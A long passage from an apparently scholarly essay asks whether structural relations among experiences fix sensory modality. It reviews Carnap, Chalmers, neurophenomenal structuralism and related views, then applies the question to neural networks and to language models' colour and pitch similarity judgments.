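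Some people think we can compare qualities across the senses. The psychologist Lawrence Marks, whom Spence and Di Stefano quote, thinks that low notes on a bassoon are more like brown or black than like yellow or white. Wicker asked people to rate how similar tones were to patches of colour and found that pitch corresponded to brightness, and loudness to contrast. The colours people judged similar to a tone seemed to depend on how high the tone was, not on its position within the octave. But the study was a poor test of octaves, because only two of the five frequencies, 300 and 600 hertz, were an octave apart.

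Such judgements may not reflect a resemblance between the sensations. Spence and Di Stefano point out that people might pair a funeral march with a weeping willow because both seem sad, and that people who have to choose will pick the best match available even if none is really similar. Even if Marks is right, Helmholtz's rule could still hold. A bassoon note might be more like brown than like yellow without any series of small steps leading from the note to the colour, just as an island can be nearer to France than to Spain without a bridge to either.

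### Carnap counts the dimensions

In *The Logical Structure of the World*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1928) tried to take the step that Helmholtz's rule leaves out. He set out to define scientific concepts without pointing at examples. Friedman (1987), in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered*, explains that Carnap thought pointing couldn't give words a shared meaning, because each person has a different series of experiences and only the structure of those experiences could be common to everyone. So Carnap couldn't define sight as the sense that gives us experiences like *this* one.

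He started with a person's whole experience at each moment and a single relation between such experiences, remembering one as similar to another. From these he constructed classes of experiences that share a sensation, such as a blue spot in one part of the visual field. He then grouped these classes into senses. The result was roughly the same as with Helmholtz's rule, which also gives several groups without naming them.

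Carnap identified sight among the senses by counting dimensions, using a definition by the mathematician Karl Menger. Roughly, a line has one dimension because you can cut off a piece of it at single points, and a surface has two because cutting off a piece requires a line. Carnap held that sight is the only sense with exactly five dimensions. Three are for colour (hue, saturation and brightness), and two are for position in the visual field. According to Friedman, Carnap gave every other sense two, three or four dimensions.

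In his 1961 preface to the second edition, Carnap confirmed that sight has five dimensions, but said this rests on biological and psychological laws about a normal person who isn't colour-blind. Some colour-blind people see colours that vary in only two dimensions, so their sight has four dimensions in all, and the sight of a person who sees only shades of grey has three. By Carnap's count, neither kind of vision would be sight, even though these people can see. His restriction avoids this problem if the aim is only to help scientists agree on what they mean by "sight", but it doesn't help explain what makes an experience visual, because colour-blind people's experience is visual too.

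Other senses could also have five dimensions. If a version of Bach-y-Rita's chair let the vibration at each point vary independently in strength, speed and regularity, those three dimensions and the two of the skin would make five, provided people could feel all the differences. Carnap's description would then fit touch as well as sight, but a vibration on the back wouldn't start to look like anything just because it could vary in one more way. The philosopher David Chalmers has similarly considered a two-dimensional field of auditory qualities.

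Hearing may already come close to sight in structure. Pitch and loudness supply two dimensions, and the direction of a sound, left or right and up or down, supplies two more. With even one dimension for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin on the same note, hearing has five. Carnap could refuse to count direction as part of what we hear, but then he would have to explain why position counts as part of what we see. Perhaps he should also have counted depth as a third dimension of visual position, which would give sight six.

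The number of dimensions can also depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Isaac describes a dataset in which people rated smells using 146 adjectives, which gives a space of 146 dimensions if we count every adjective. A later analysis of the same data found that a two-dimensional curved surface preserved the distances between smells. For pitch, the number depends on how we define a dimension. Shepard's helix needs three-dimensional space to hold it, but it is a line, so it has only one dimension by Menger's definition. Isaac adds that the musical torus is a set of separate points, since the positions between notes have no significance in the Western scale. A finite set of separate points has zero dimensions by Menger's definition.

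Carnap's method also has trouble identifying individual colours. Friedman notes that Carnap could separate colour from position in the visual field by their different numbers of dimensions, but couldn't yet say which colour was green. Carnap could define green as the colour of foliage only after he had constructed the physical world. We could find green in the circle of 12 hues the same way, but we would be using its relation to leaves, which isn't one of the similarities among hues.

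Carnap knew that two relations can have the same structure. For example, the order of moments in time and the order of points on a line are both continuous and one-dimensional. He thought we could still tell them apart by their places in a larger system, because the line belongs to a three-dimensional space and the sequence of moments doesn't. We might be able to tell apart two senses whose similarities matched perfectly in the same way.

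## Can a structuralist tell one sense from another?

Human sight and hearing differ in structure, since people can hear two notes at once but can't see two hues in one spot. But structuralists make a claim about every possible experience, not just human ones. To refute it, an opponent needs only a possible creature that has two senses with the same structure.

1. If relations to other experiences fix what an experience is like, then experiences at matching places in two isomorphic senses are alike.
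2. Two senses could be isomorphic.
3. Experiences at matching places in those senses could still differ as much as a sight differs from a sound.
4. So relations to other experiences don't fix what an experience is like.

The first step relies on isomorphic structures being structurally indistinguishable. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), who favour structuralism, accept this in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*. If an experience is nothing more than a place in a structure, then experiences at matching places in isomorphic structures must be the same.

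Very simple human senses may illustrate the second and third steps. Fink and colleagues mention the feeling of up versus down, and of hunger versus satiety. Each seems to be little more than a scale between two opposites, so we can match one scale with the other, but being hungry doesn't feel like being upside down. Grice's Martians are a richer example. The colours they see through their upper eyes could match those they see through their lower ones one for one, even though the Martians say there is all the difference in the world between the two experiences.

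The Martians' answer is less of a problem for structuralists than it seems. If blue through the upper eyes is very unlike blue through the lower ones, that dissimilarity is a relation between experiences. From a full list of a Martian's similarity judgements, we could tell that it has two sets of colours and so, apparently, two senses. But, as with Helmholtz's rule, we couldn't tell which sense is like human sight.

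Someone who thinks that relations beyond a single sense also matter can reject step 1 of the argument, because two senses might match internally but relate differently to everything else. Someone who thinks that any sense with the structure of sight would be sight can reject step 3. People who believe that experiences have an intrinsic nature, independent of their relations, accept the whole argument.

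### Colours or sounds in a two-dimensional field

Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, gives the problem a mathematical form. He pretends that all experience is visual and consists of colours spread over a flat field. Two numbers, x and y, give a place in the field, and three more, a, b and c, give the colour there on a red-green axis, a yellow-blue axis and a brightness axis. All five numbers lie between −1 and 1. If A is the set of numbers in that range, a whole visual experience is a function

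f: A² → A³,

which assigns a colour to every place. For example, f(−0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0, 0) could mean that there is a pure red of medium brightness halfway to the left edge and halfway to the top.

Chalmers compares three ways of specifying what the numbers stand for.

| Specification | What the five dimensions are | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | redness, blueness, brightness, left-right and up-down | perhaps nothing |
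| Intermediate | three dimensions of colour and two of space | which colour is which |
| Weak | five dimensions of experience | whether there are any colours at all |

The strong specification is hardly structural, since nobody can understand it without knowing what redness and blueness are. The intermediate one still relies on the idea of colour, and it doesn't distinguish red from blue. The numbers (1, 0, 1) stand for bright red if the axes are in the order red, blue, brightness, but for bright blue if the first two are swapped.

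Only the weak specification comes close to pure structure, and it seems to leave open whether f describes colours or sounds. Perhaps a creature could have a two-dimensional field of sounds in which the same numbers described what it heard at each place. Chalmers notes that a certain sort of structuralist will deny this, because they think the difference between visual and auditory qualities is ultimately structural.

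Their denial is more reasonable than it may seem. The sounds would need two qualities that each run between opposites through a neutral midpoint, as colours do between red and green. Three numbers would also have to capture everything the creature could hear at one place, which rules out most chords. When we try to imagine this field, we probably imagine something like human notes, which have relations that the function excludes. Without those relations, it is much less obvious that we are still imagining sounds. But it isn't obvious that we are imagining colours either, so this objection weakens step 3 without refuting it.

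The weak specification also needs a limit on what counts as a dimension. Chalmers points out that if any assignment of numbers to experiences will do, we can make almost any set of experiences fit the specification. For example, we could number smells so that they fit the description of a visual field. A structuralist therefore has to require natural dimensions, such as those along which people notice similarities.

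Chalmers's main reason for rejecting structuralism is the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Chalmers argues that Mary could learn every structural fact about the experience of seeing roses and still not know what seeing them is like. A similar case for modality is a scientist deaf from birth who knows every relation among sounds. It's hard to believe she could work out from those relations what hearing is like.

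Rosenthal thinks we can describe an experience to someone who has never had it by comparing it with other experiences. This works well for a missing shade of blue, but the deaf scientist has no experience of sound to start from.

Even if she can't work out what hearing is like, the relations may still determine it. She knows how sounds are related, but she doesn't have experiences related in those ways. A structuralist can say that she lacks the experiences, rather than knowledge of some further fact about them. Chalmers thinks the most consistent position for a structuralist is something like this, which accepts the weak specification and denies that it leaves anything out.

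### Relations across the whole of experience

Fink and colleagues call their position neurophenomenal structuralism. It assumes that an experience's place in a structure makes it the experience it is, and that the brain activity underlying experiences has a matching structure. They defend the first assumption mainly as a principle for scientific research, though they are sympathetic to the stronger claim that there is nothing more to an experience than its relations.

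Fink and colleagues illustrate the second assumption with a 2009 experiment by Brouwer and Heeger, who scanned people's brains while showing them eight equally light colours, evenly spaced round a circle. In a visual area called V4, the activity patterns formed a ring that matched the circle of colours. In the primary visual cortex they didn't, although the researchers could identify the colours more accurately from activity there than from activity in V4. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the better candidate for the basis of colour experience.

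This method works when we already know that the experiences are of colours. If part of the auditory cortex showed the same ring when people heard certain sounds, its structure alone wouldn't rule it out as a basis for colour experience. Fink and colleagues accept that several areas might have the right structure, and they recommend combining structure with other evidence.

Their approach leads to holism, the view that each experience depends on its relations to all the others. They think that people with red-green colour blindness experience every colour, not just red and green, differently from other people. They add that if you could only ever experience one colour, you couldn't know which colour it was, or even that it was a colour.

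Fink and colleagues sometimes mean relations to other experiences in the same domain, such as colour, and sometimes relations to all other experiences. This matters for the argument about isomorphic senses. If only relations within a domain count, hunger and the feeling of up and down should be alike, provided each is just a scale between two opposites. If all relations count, a holist can reject step 1, because hunger is presumably more like thirst than like dizziness, whereas feeling upside down is more like dizziness.

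This reply works only if there are enough relations between different kinds of experience. Fleming and Shea say in *Quality space computations for consciousness* that different kinds of experience seem to fall into separate spaces. We can compare two objects in colour or in size, but we may not experience any similarity between the colour of one and the size of the other. If no experience in one sense is similar to any experience in another, putting all the senses into one collection adds little, as with the separate rings of hues and pitch classes. Fleming and Shea allow that people can make some comparisons across kinds, such as between sounds and shapes, and call for more experiments.

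A holist who appeals to relations between the senses still has to consider what would happen if all the senses were exchanged together, because those relations can change when two senses are exchanged but stay the same when all of them are. Suppose someone experiences a sight, a sound, a touch and a smell. The sight and the touch are 7 units apart in dissimilarity, as are the sound and the smell, and every other pair is 9 apart. Exchanging only the sight and the sound changes the relations, because the touch is 7 from the sight but 9 from the sound. If we also exchange the touch and the smell, every distance stays the same, because the two pairs that are 7 apart trade places.

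Human experience is surely less symmetrical than this. Sight and touch agree closely about shape, while hearing and smell seem to have nothing comparable in common. The senses also differ in their internal structure, so probably no rearrangement of human experiences would preserve every relation among them. The opponent could instead imagine a second person whose experiences are all unlike ours but are related to one another exactly as ours are. A holist has to say that such a person is impossible, because on the holist's view anyone whose experiences were related in that way would have experiences just like ours.

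The opponent's intuition has less support here than it did at the start. We know that a sight differs from a sound because we have experienced both, but we have no example of an experience that occupies the place of sight without being visual. Neither the holist nor the opponent has shown whether such experiences are possible.

Holism across the senses also implies that relations to smells help to fix what red is like, so people who lose their sense of smell should find that red looks at least slightly different. Yet colours don't seem to change when you have a heavy cold. A holist might reply that a cold only blocks the stimuli, and that experiences of smell remain possible. Or perhaps relations to other colours make an experience red, while relations to the other senses make it visual. But then a creature whose only sense was sight couldn't have visual experiences, however many colours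 it could distinguish, which is hard to accept.

### Adding the stimuli that people can tell apart

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds quality spaces from pairs of physical stimuli that are just noticeably different, rather than from people's reports of how similar their experiences are. Two stimuli are just noticeably different if a person can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any closer. An experimenter could map colours by starting with one, finding those just noticeably different from it, and repeating this with each new colour until the map included every colour the person can distinguish. Since people can tell two stimuli apart only if the stimuli produce different mental qualities, Rosenthal takes the map of stimuli to be a map of qualities too.

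He prefers this method because experimenters can present the same stimulus again but can't check independently whether it produces the same experience. In experiments he cites, people were slower and less accurate when matching the colours they seemed to see than when matching the colours of the objects themselves. He also doubts that every question about similarity, such as whether red is more like turquoise or forest green, has a clear answer.

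The method gives Rosenthal a way to distinguish the senses. A light and a sound can't be just noticeably different, because making them physically closer would never make them indistinguishable. Sorting stimuli this way produces much the same groups as Helmholtz's rule about gradual transitions, but because the groups consist of physical stimuli, we can also name them. Sight is the sense that lets us discriminate lights, and hearing the sense that lets us discriminate sounds.

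Rosenthal can also distinguish a seen square from a felt one. We see a shape through boundaries between colours and feel it through boundaries between pressures. He therefore thinks each sense has its own qualities of shape and size, and that we learn early in life how the qualities of one sense correspond to those of another.

Rosenthal's addition is relational, but it relates experiences to things outside the mind. Two senses with the same internal structure can differ because one lets us discriminate lights and the other sounds. He could accept the conclusion of the argument about isomorphic senses, because it concerns only relations among experiences. His theory also avoids the problem about colds, because he rejects holism. He holds that each quality depends only on discriminating a stimulus from its barely distinguishable neighbours, so losing the sense of smell needn't affect the experience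 of red.

The theory has more trouble with du Bois-Reymond's imaginary patient, whose ears are connected to the brain's visual pathway. Suppose the patient sees flashes in response to sounds, and tells loud sounds from soft ones by the brightness of the flashes. According to the theory, these experiences should count as auditory qualities because the patient uses them to discriminate sounds, but the patient insists that they look like flashes.

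Rosenthal could reply that the patient has auditory qualities that appear visual, because he distinguishes a quality's role in perception from how it appears to the person. An experience appears visual if things seem to the person as they do when the person sees something, and he treats sincere reports as the best evidence of this. But the question is what makes an experience appear visual, and the present stimulus doesn't explain that here. The patient's years of ordinary seeing might explain it. Someone blind from birth has no such history, so it couldn't explain why that person saw a flash at the first electrical pulse to the visual cortex, if that ever happened.

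### Adding what the brain does with a pattern

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, look for the missing relations inside the brain. Researchers learn about quality spaces from what people say and do. Paßler and Doerig infer that if a structure in the brain underlies a quality space, it must affect what people say and do in a way that preserves the structure. They propose four criteria:

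- sensitivity: changes in the structure must affect later processing. Moving a neuron while keeping all its connections wouldn't do so, so the layout of a map on the cortex can't be what matters.
- organisation: small changes must have small effects on what people report, and large changes large ones. Disabling a neuron that is already silent changes what the network could do but has no effect on current processing.
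- exploitation: later processing must actually use the similarities between patterns. If it registers only the most active cell, then orange is as different from red as it is from blue, even if the original patterns for orange and red overlap.
- contextualisation: we must consider how the structure connects with the rest of the brain, because two matching structures can have different contents.

Paßler and Doerig illustrate contextualisation with colour and emotion. We can arrange colours along a red-green axis and a blue-yellow axis, and emotions along one axis from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to excited. If two groups of neurons have activity patterns with the same two-dimensional structure, we can't tell from the patterns alone which group deals with colours and which with emotions. They argue that we have to look at what feeds into each group and what later processes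 do with its output. The two groups could even exchange roles if they had suitable new connections.

They therefore reject the idea that matching local structures must produce matching experiences. What they add is still relational, because it consists of causal and computational relations between a pattern, its inputs, the rest of the brain and behaviour. The sensorimotor account also appeals to relations, but the ones added here needn't involve movement.

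One weakness is that their examples mostly concern what a signal represents. A firefly's flash signals a mate to other fireflies and a meal to a predator, so the meaning of a signal depends on who uses it. It's a further step to say that what an experience is like also depends on its use. Someone who shares Block's doubt about the rewired ferrets could accept that context determines whether a pattern carries information about light or sound, but still deny that it determines whether the experience is visual or auditory.

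Context can also support two answers in the same case. In the patient with crossed nerves, the visual cortex now receives its input from the ear, but at first the rest of the brain still processes that area's activity as information about light. Paßler and Doerig emphasize later processing, so their account suggests that the patient would at first see thunder and might come to hear it as the rest of the brain adapted. That would be a change from dominance to deference. This is an attractive explanation of why both might occur, but nobody has tested it in such a patient.

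### Adding possibilities

A structuralist could also include relations to experiences a person could have but isn't having. Fleming and Shea distinguish two views about this. On the instantiated-relations view, you experience only relations between experiences you are having. They compare an experience to the level of mercury in a thermometer, which gives one temperature without showing how it relates to the others. On the whole-structure view, even a single experience depends on the whole quality space. They compare this to the dot on a phone's map, which shows where you are relative to everywhere else on the map.

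Researchers could test the whole-structure view by altering part of the network that produces a quality space and then artificially recreating one of the original activity patterns. If the whole structure matters, the experience should differ even though the local pattern is the same. Fleming and Shea cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which training meant to strengthen connections between two places in the visual field changed how far apart people perceived other, untrained places to be. This is suggestive, but the training may have changed the activity patterns at those places too, in which case the result doesn't show that the wider structure matters in its own right.

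The whole-structure view fits theories that say experience depends on activity in the sensory areas, where the whole network is already present. It is harder to combine with theories that say the brain must copy sensory information elsewhere before we become conscious of it, because the brain would then have to copy the entire structure.

Relations to possible experiences are still relations, but adding them doesn't answer the argument about isomorphic senses if the possible experiences match too. Fleming and Shea don't have to answer it, because they distinguish the claim that quality spaces exist from the claim that relations make an experience what it is. They say that dimensions such as size or colour give an experience its particular character. Paßler and Doerig object that this doesn't explain what makes something a dimension of colour.

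Mendola (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *The Neural Structure of Consciousness*, also appeals to possibilities, but to those of the nervous system. He compares a real submarine with a model whose rudder doesn't move. The model may match the submarine part for part, but its rudder can't move to the other positions the real one could take. Two things share what Mendola calls modal structure only if both their actual and possible states match. When you see scarlet, your visual system could instead have been in the states that go with green or orange. Mendola thinks these possibilities explain why scarlet seems essentially similar to some colours and unlike others.

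This addition is also relational. It concerns how a state of the nervous system relates to its alternatives and how the system links possible stimuli with possible actions. But Mendola's own examples suggest that shared modal structure isn't enough to fix the modality. He imagines creatures who experience left as right, red as green, yellow as blue and black as white, with similar reversals in taste and smell. They manage as well as we do, and their experience has the same modal structure as ours, although by hypothesis the experience itself is different. (He adds that such simple colour reversals fail in ways he discusses later.) He even allows that lengths could be exchanged with colours, provided the similarities stayed the same.

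If an exchange of lengths and colours preserves modal structure, then modal structure in general can't explain why one experience is of a length and another of a colour. Mendola answers that the specific modal structure of human neurophysiology matters. "Specific" could refer to a more detailed pattern or to the living nerve cells themselves. A more detailed pattern is still relational, but another sense might share it. If the cells themselves matter, they could distinguish two senses with the same pattern, but the theory would no longer be purely structuralist.

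### Do experiences have an intrinsic nature?

People who accept the argument about isomorphic senses usually conclude that experiences have an intrinsic nature, which doesn't depend on what else the person could experience. Fink and colleagues attribute this view to the philosopher Philip Goff, among others. On this view, someone who had only experienced one colour could still know which colour it was. An experience's place in a quality space might identify it, as a seat number identifies a passenger, but it wouldn't determine the experience's nature.

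The view has some intuitive support, because relations often seem to depend on the things related. One tower is taller than another because of the height of each. Orange seems more similar to red than to green because of how the three colours look, which suggests that structuralists have the explanation backwards. Fink and colleagues quote the philosopher Austen Clark's reply that the impression of an intrinsic orange is an illusion, and that only relational facts make an experience one of orange.

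Some evidence suggests that we perceive colours partly through comparison. Fink and colleagues note that people may be able to distinguish two very similar blues side by side but not one after the other. If they grasped the intrinsic nature of each blue exactly, they should be able to distinguish them either way, unless they forget the first blue too quickly. This evidence is hard to extend to modality, because we can tell seeing a blue from hearing a tone without experiencing the two together.

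Structuralists also object that a purely intrinsic difference would be undetectable. If two people's experiences differed intrinsically, but each person's experiences were related in the same ways to one another, to stimuli and to actions, the two people would make the same similarity judgements, discriminate the same stimuli and describe their experiences in the same words. Fink and colleagues doubt that science could have any access to such a difference.

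Rosenthal argues against undetectable inversions, in which one person's qualities are reversed relative to another's. If a quality space has no symmetry, reversing it changes the relations between qualities, and tests could detect the change. If the space is symmetrical, he says, the qualities on one side are identical with those on the other, so there is nothing to reverse.

The claim that symmetrical places in a space always hold the same quality seems mistaken. The idealised circle of 12 hues is symmetrical about a line through the gap between any two neighbours. If the claim were true, red would be the same as orange, orange the same as yellow, and so on round the circle, so there would be only one hue. But the 12 hues are different, because each is some distance from the others. Rosenthal doesn't really need the claim, since on his own theory we can distinguish the two sides of a symmetrical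 space by the stimuli they help us discriminate.

A defender of intrinsic natures can reply that you may be able to know about a difference that other people can't detect. In a 2022 note, Chalmers says that we can plausibly know non-structural qualities such as the redness of an experience, unlike any hidden nature of physical things. You know what red is like by seeing it, even if you can't check that it is like that for anyone else. But this knowledge is limited too, because you wouldn't notice if someone swapped all your experiences overnight for others with the same relations to one another and altered your memories to match.

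Chalmers therefore accepts a practical structuralism, on which the science of consciousness should concentrate on structure even though experience involves more than structure. This seems a fair response to the charge that purely intrinsic differences are undetectable. Undetectability is a good reason to leave them out of most experiments but a weak reason to deny that they exist. A more serious problem for the intrinsic view is the comparative question. If what makes an experience visual is independent of all its relations, then no discovery about the source, pattern or use of activity in the visual cortex could explain why that activity goes with sight rather than hearing. We could only list which activity goes with which experience, and Hurley and Noë thought such a list would leave the comparative question unanswered.

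## What would make an AI system's state visual-like, auditory-like or neither?

Asking whether an AI system's state is visual-like presupposes that the system has experiences. None of the evidence about ferrets, blind people or substitution devices shows that any AI system does, and researchers disagree widely about it. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combined confidence in different theories of consciousness with evidence about particular systems. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and they warn against treating this as an established range. They also distinguish the question of what consciousness is from what they call the mapping problem, which asks which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. Hurley and Noë's comparative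 question is part of the mapping problem, so someone who doubts that machines have experiences can still ask what would make such an experience visual-like if they had any.

An AI system is in some ways easier to study than a ferret, because researchers can read every number inside it, give it any input and run it again from the same starting point. But its reports of its experience are much less useful than a blind person's. A language model is trained on many human descriptions of seeing, so it would probably describe seeing convincingly whether or not it had any visual-like experience.

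### From pixels, sounds and words to vectors

A neural network works only on numbers. A digital photograph is already a grid of numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. An audio recording is a list of air pressure measurements. Software splits text into words or parts of words and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes on a new list. During training, a program changes the weights until the network's output is useful, such as correct labels for photographs. The list of numbers at any layer is a vector, which we can picture as an arrow or a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

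Suppose that a layer of a network produces only two numbers for each colour. Red gives (1, 0), orange (0.8, 0.6) and green (0, 1). We can measure how similar two of these vectors are with their inner product, which is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. It is 0.8 for red and orange, 0.6 for orange and green, and 0 for red and green. To compare the network with people, experimenters ask people to rate the similarity of the same pairs of colours and check whether the ratings rise and fall with the inner products.

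If we rotate all three vectors by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), but their inner products are still 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The similarities therefore depend on the vectors' positions relative to one another, not on their individual coordinates. Three sounds could produce the same similarities, so the similarities don't identify the vectors as colours.

### A picture network that receives sound

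A spectrogram is a picture of a sound. Time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. In *AST*, Gong, Chung and Glass (2021) took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and adapted it to recognise sounds from their spectrograms.

Their method turns ten seconds of sound into a grid of 128 frequency bands by about 1,000 moments, then cuts the grid into about 1,200 overlapping square patches. The network converts each patch into a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector for the patch's position. The original network had learned position vectors for a 24 by 24 grid of patches in a photograph. Gong and colleagues cropped and stretched this grid to fit the spectrogram, so what the network had learned about vertical position now applied to frequency, and what it had learned about horizontal position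 applied to time. They also replaced the final layer, which had classified photographs, with one for 527 kinds of sound, and retrained the network on clips from YouTube.

Training on photographs first helped considerably. The researchers scored the network from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked clips containing a given sound above clips without it. When trained on 22,000 clips, the network scored 0.347 with the photograph training and 0.148 without it. With two million clips, the scores were 0.459 and 0.366. When the network kept what it had learned from photographs except for its position vectors, which it learned from scratch, its score with 22,000 clips fell from 0.347 to 0.305.

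These results suggest that some of what helps to recognise a picture also helps to recognise a spectrogram. But the same basic operations may suit both tasks, so the results don't show that the network's states remain visual-like when it processes sound. Spectrograms also differ from ordinary pictures, as *ASiT* (2022) notes. In a picture, a near object hides what is behind it, whereas simultaneous sounds add together. Moving a dog up in a photograph leaves it the same dog, but moving a bark up in a spectrogram raises its pitch.

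The vOICe uses nearly the same code in reverse, turning images into sound, so a spectrogram of its sound looks roughly like the original image. If the vOICe converted a picture of a cup into sound and a microphone passed that sound to Gong and colleagues' network, the network would receive a somewhat distorted picture of the cup.

If the source of the input determines modality, the network's states are auditory-like, because the spectrogram comes from sound. But someone could print the spectrogram, photograph it and give the network the photograph. If the photograph yielded exactly the same grid of numbers, everything that happened inside the network would be the same. Anyone who thinks that experience depends only on what happens inside a system must then conclude that the source makes no difference to the experience. This case changes the source while keeping the pattern the same, which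 the ferret experiments couldn't do. One can still hold that the source determines modality, but then two networks in identical states would have different kinds of experience because one has a microphone and the other a camera.

Similarity structure is harder to assess, because Gong and colleagues measured how well the network labels sounds, not how similar its vectors for different sounds are. Researchers could play it pairs of notes and compare the vectors with people's judgments of pitch, but the results might be ambiguous. A spectrogram shows a musical note as a stack of lines, at the note's own frequency and at multiples of it. When C and E sound together, their stacks remain distinct because their lines are at different heights. These relations resemble hearing if we treat height as pitch, since a listener can pick out each note in a chord, but they also resemble sight if we treat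 height as position, since we can see two spots of light in different places at once.

The network doesn't move, so by the sensorimotor criterion its states are neither visual-like nor auditory-like. If we put it in a robot with a microphone, the spectrogram would get brighter as the robot approached a radio, but the pattern wouldn't expand, which is how hearing depends on movement. If the robot instead carried a camera connected to the vOICe, an object would take up more of each spectrogram as the robot approached it, and would disappear from the spectrogram when a screen blocked the camera's view of it, as happens in vision.

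A state's computational context, meaning what feeds into it and what later processing does with it, supports different classifications before and after retraining. The original network would classify a spectrogram as a kind of object, as it would a photograph, which favours calling its states visual-like. After retraining, the final layer classifies the same input as a kind of sound. But retraining changes the weights in many small steps, and there is no obvious point at which the context would begin to favour hearing. An engineer could also attach both final layers at once, and the same vector would then help to classify both pictures and sounds.

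| Criterion | Picture network given a spectrogram | After retraining on sounds | Retrained network in a robot with a camera and the vOICe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of input | auditory-like | auditory-like | visual-like if we count the light, auditory-like if we count the sound |
| Similarity structure | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Sensorimotor contingencies | neither | neither | visual-like |
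| Computational context | visual-like | auditory-like | auditory-like |

The criteria agree for most human experiences, but not for any of these three systems. More facts about the systems won't settle the disagreement, because we already know how they work and still need to decide which facts matter. Chandaria and colleagues find something similar in the debate about whether AI is conscious at all. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from a system's behaviour through its computations to its exchange with its surroundings. Someone who thinks computation is critical has a reason to judge modality by context, and someone who thinks the exchange with the surroundings is critical has a reason to use sensorimotor contingencies.

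### Language models that reproduce human judgments

Similarity structure is easier to measure in language models, because experimenters can ask them for ratings. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports such ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Its six modalities are colour, pitch, loudness, timbre, taste and speech consonants, although four of these belong to hearing.

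The models received descriptions, not the stimuli. For colours, the researchers put two web colour codes, such as #FF0000 for red, in each prompt and asked for a similarity rating between 0 and 1. They also included three pairs with human ratings to show the model what form its answer should take. They averaged ten ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with human data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

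| Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 25 musical tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| 8 tones of different loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| 12 musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

For tones and consonants, GPT-4's similarity ratings matched people's about as well as the ratings from two halves of the human group matched each other. The models' ratings also rose for notes an octave apart, and the tones formed a helix when arranged by similarity, as they do for human listeners.

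A correlation can be high even if a model gets only the broad groups right, for example by rating all reds as similar to one another and different from all blues. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used a stricter test that comes close to testing for an isomorphism. They took the dissimilarities among 93 colours from people and from a model, removed the colour names, and had a program search for the matching between the two sets that best preserved the dissimilarities. They then counted how many colours the program had matched with themselves, where guessing would get one right on average.

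| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| A standard formula for colour differences (LAB) | 0.71 | 4 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

The formula's correlation is nearly as high as GPT-4's, yet the program could match hardly any of the formula's colours, so GPT-4 wasn't simply applying this formula. GPT-4 may not have learned the structure from text alone, since its training also included images. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the other models about as much for pitch and taste as for colour, which suggests that images weren't the main reason for the improvement. When Kawakita and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4 patches of colour instead of codes, it matched people slightly less well.

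GPT-4 matched the typical structure of colour more closely than the participants with red-green colour blindness did. If a close match were what made a state visual-like, GPT-4's states would have a better claim to be visual-like than those participants' experiences. But the participants can see, so a close match isn't necessary. A structuralist can answer that their experiences share other parts of the structure of sight, such as a field of positions, which the colour test leaves out. In that case, GPT-4's success on the test shows a match with only part of that structure.

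A match doesn't seem to be enough either. The ratings are answers about colours, and someone can give correct answers about colours without seeing them. A blind person can learn that purple is more like blue than like yellow, and a printed table could contain all 4,278 dissimilarities among the 93 colours without having any experiences. GPT-4 may be in the position of the deaf scientist who knows how all sounds are related. Marjieh and colleagues and Kawakita and colleagues have shown that the models encode facts about colour, which is different from having states that are related to one another in the way colour experiences are.

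Another finding supports this interpretation. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes for 330 colours and asked it to name them in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue. When asked in Russian, GPT-4 followed the Russian division, even though the codes were the same. If its answers reported how the colours looked, changing the language of the question would have to change their appearance. It is simpler to suppose that the model has learned how speakers of each language use their colour words.

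Language models have also learned which senses go with which words. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense. The larger models' ratings came close to the human ones, but differed from them significantly more than people's ratings differed from one another. If a model rates "thunder" as strongly auditory, it has learned that people hear thunder, but we can't infer that any of its states is auditory-like.

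Structuralists should therefore look at the vectors inside a model, not just its answers. But even if the distances between the vectors for colour codes exactly matched the distances between colours in human experience, the vectors might still be more like thoughts about colours than like visual experiences. Thoughts can be related to each other in the same way as the things they are about. The thought of red is arguably closer to the thought of orange than to the thought of green, but a person can think about red without seeing or picturing it.

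*Engineering Sentience* (2025) defines a functional kind of sentience by two features of sensory signals. They must be qualitative, which requires the system to represent how similar each experience is to all the others available in the same modality. They must also be assertoric, meaning that the system treats them as showing how the world is now and can't easily ignore them. A colour code in a prompt hardly meets the second condition, since a model can discuss #FF0000 without taking anything in front of it to be red. A robot that stops when its camera detects a red light comes closer. But the definition refers to experiences "of this modality", so it assumes that modalities are already divided and doesn't specify which one is sight.

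### Do image and text networks converge?

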